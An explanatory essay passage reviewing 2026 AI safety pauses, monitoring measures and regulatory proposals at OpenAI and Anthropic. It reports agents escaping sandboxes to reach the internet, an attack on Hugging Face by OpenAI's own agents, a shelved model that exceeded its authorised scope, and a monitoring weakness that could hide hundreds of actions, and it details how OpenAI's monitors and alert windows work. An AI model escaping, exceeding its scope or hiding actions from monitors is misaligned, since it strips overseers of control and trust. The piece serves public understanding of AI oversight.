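Christiano fears that machine learning could see a surge like the one in AI mathematics in October 2026. BetaKit reports that he called that surge an "extremely alarming warning shot" for many people. He said there was no evidence that AI progress would slow down in the next four years. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge said he believed he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, but Common Dreams described the claim as unverified.

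Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because a program can easily check a proof. Some work in machine learning has the same advantage, since a researcher can quickly measure whether a change makes a program run faster on a chip. A new design for a large model is much harder to judge, because testing it may require an expensive training run. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that progress will accelerate in mathematics, coding and other easily checked work without accelerating much elsewhere. In that case, AI might improve quickly at the parts of its own development that are easy to measure, while people would still have to judge the rest. The October results make Christiano's fear more credible, but they don't show how much of AI research is as easy to check as a proof.

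### Pauses, delays and a shelved model

In 2026, AI companies repeatedly interrupted their own work because they were worried about safety.

| When | Company | What it stopped or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
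| August | Anthropic | Riskier training environments and outside tests of hacking | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next flagship model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI used the August pause to strengthen its monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Programs now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It accepted an increase of about 20% in the cost of the computing it monitors this way. But in the hour this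 process allows, 1,200 agents could do 1,200 hours of work even if they worked no faster than people.

The September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents attack its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it restarted training on 1 October, according to its account, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while evading its monitors.

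Outside reviewers were less reassuring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

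Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Safety testing is supposed to lead to decisions like this. The series continued, however, and Epoch AI later tested a model called GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic's latest delay was more of a precaution. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said that no incident had caused it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was transferring more than 100 other employees. It also dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, which is reassuring, though it is worrying that there were so many. Smaller-scale research continued, so progress did not necessarily stop during the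 six weeks without pretraining. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

### Late discoveries and weak promises

People took much longer to discover some of the failures than to respond to them. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th, three days after it ended. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company discovered on the 20th, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out. Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, a Russian news report, also places OpenAI's admission some days after Hugging Face's disclosure. By 23 October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It had been reviewing past activity since July, so some of those organisations may have gone weeks or months without knowing.

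The companies' promises also proved easy to change. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, tied the development of more capable models to stronger safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 without first defining the next level of danger as fully as it had once promised. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had gone further and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and that it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Amodei still delayed a training run nine months later, but by then nobody could have held him to a promise to do so.

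Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that rigorous research on AI risk could take decades, so companies should try out rough commitments early and revise them as they notice problems. That makes sense in a field that changes every few months, but it also lets companies weaken their commitments quickly, and outsiders can only object. In May, METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey.

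The American government mostly let the companies regulate themselves. On 29 September, Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce the accord. Earlier that month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a stricter bill that would ban superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place.

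An agreement between competing companies to hold back their products could break antitrust law, and OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is OpenAI Pushing To ‘Pace’ AI Development*. Anthropic and OpenAI both released products on 7 October, weeks after their chief executives had agreed that the industry should slow down, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. One was a cheap model and the other a new interface, and they may not have advanced the state of the art.

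### Speed limits

On 30 November, Amodei asked Congress for compulsory limits. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of the same article, gives the details. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and a regulator could extend the wait. Safety and security work would have limited exemptions. Amodei also wants inspectors inside the companies and wants the government to be able to block dangerous releases.

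The waiting period would put a legal minimum on Ord's generation time. With a 90-day wait, a company could complete the loop at most about four times a year. This would rule out the most extreme kind of growth, but each jump could still be very large. OpenAI's proposal, published a few hours later, deals with the size of the jumps. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, suggested a ceiling on how far a superintelligence may surpass people. The ceiling would rise only as companies proved they could control each level. They did not say what role the government would have or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

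Both proposals depend on measuring capability well, but OpenAI's chief scientist admitted that laboratories calculate its preferred measure in different ways. The proposals also need political support. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, disagrees that the industry should slow down, and Trump has been sceptical too. If the limits applied only in America, a Chinese company could catch up during each wait.

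### Would the same corrections work on stronger systems?

Optimists can find much encouragement in the events of 2026. Every known incident ended with people still in charge, and companies stopped valuable work several times although no law required it. Investors did not punish them for stopping, and Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Failures were visible and people responded to them, as Carlsmith had hoped.

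A pessimist will point out that most of the pauses lasted days or weeks, that the companies decided for themselves when to restart, and that the pace of progress at Anthropic roughly doubled during the same period. The most serious incident also got past the safeguards meant to prevent it, and the victim disclosed it before the company responsible understood what had happened.

Both readings fit the record, because the repairs of 2026 worked under conditions that may not last. Staff could examine what the agents had done, and no agent is known to have resisted being paused. The repairs took weeks, and the systems did not become vastly more capable in that time. If research speeds up a great deal, repairs that take as long might come one or two AI generations too late. Better tools could shorten them, and OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against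 other models. That would help people keep pace, provided the defending models do not share the weaknesses of the systems they watch.

Someone who knows only that people corrected all 20 past failures might use a simple rule of probability to put the chance of correcting the next one at 21 in 22, or about 95%. The rule assumes that the next failure will be of the same kind. A system able to hide its actions or prevent its own shutdown would be a different kind of failure, so the earlier successes would be much weaker evidence that people could correct it. The weakness that METR and Redwood found in OpenAI's monitoring is closer to that case because it could have hidden hundreds of actions, but the reviewers had time to look for it.
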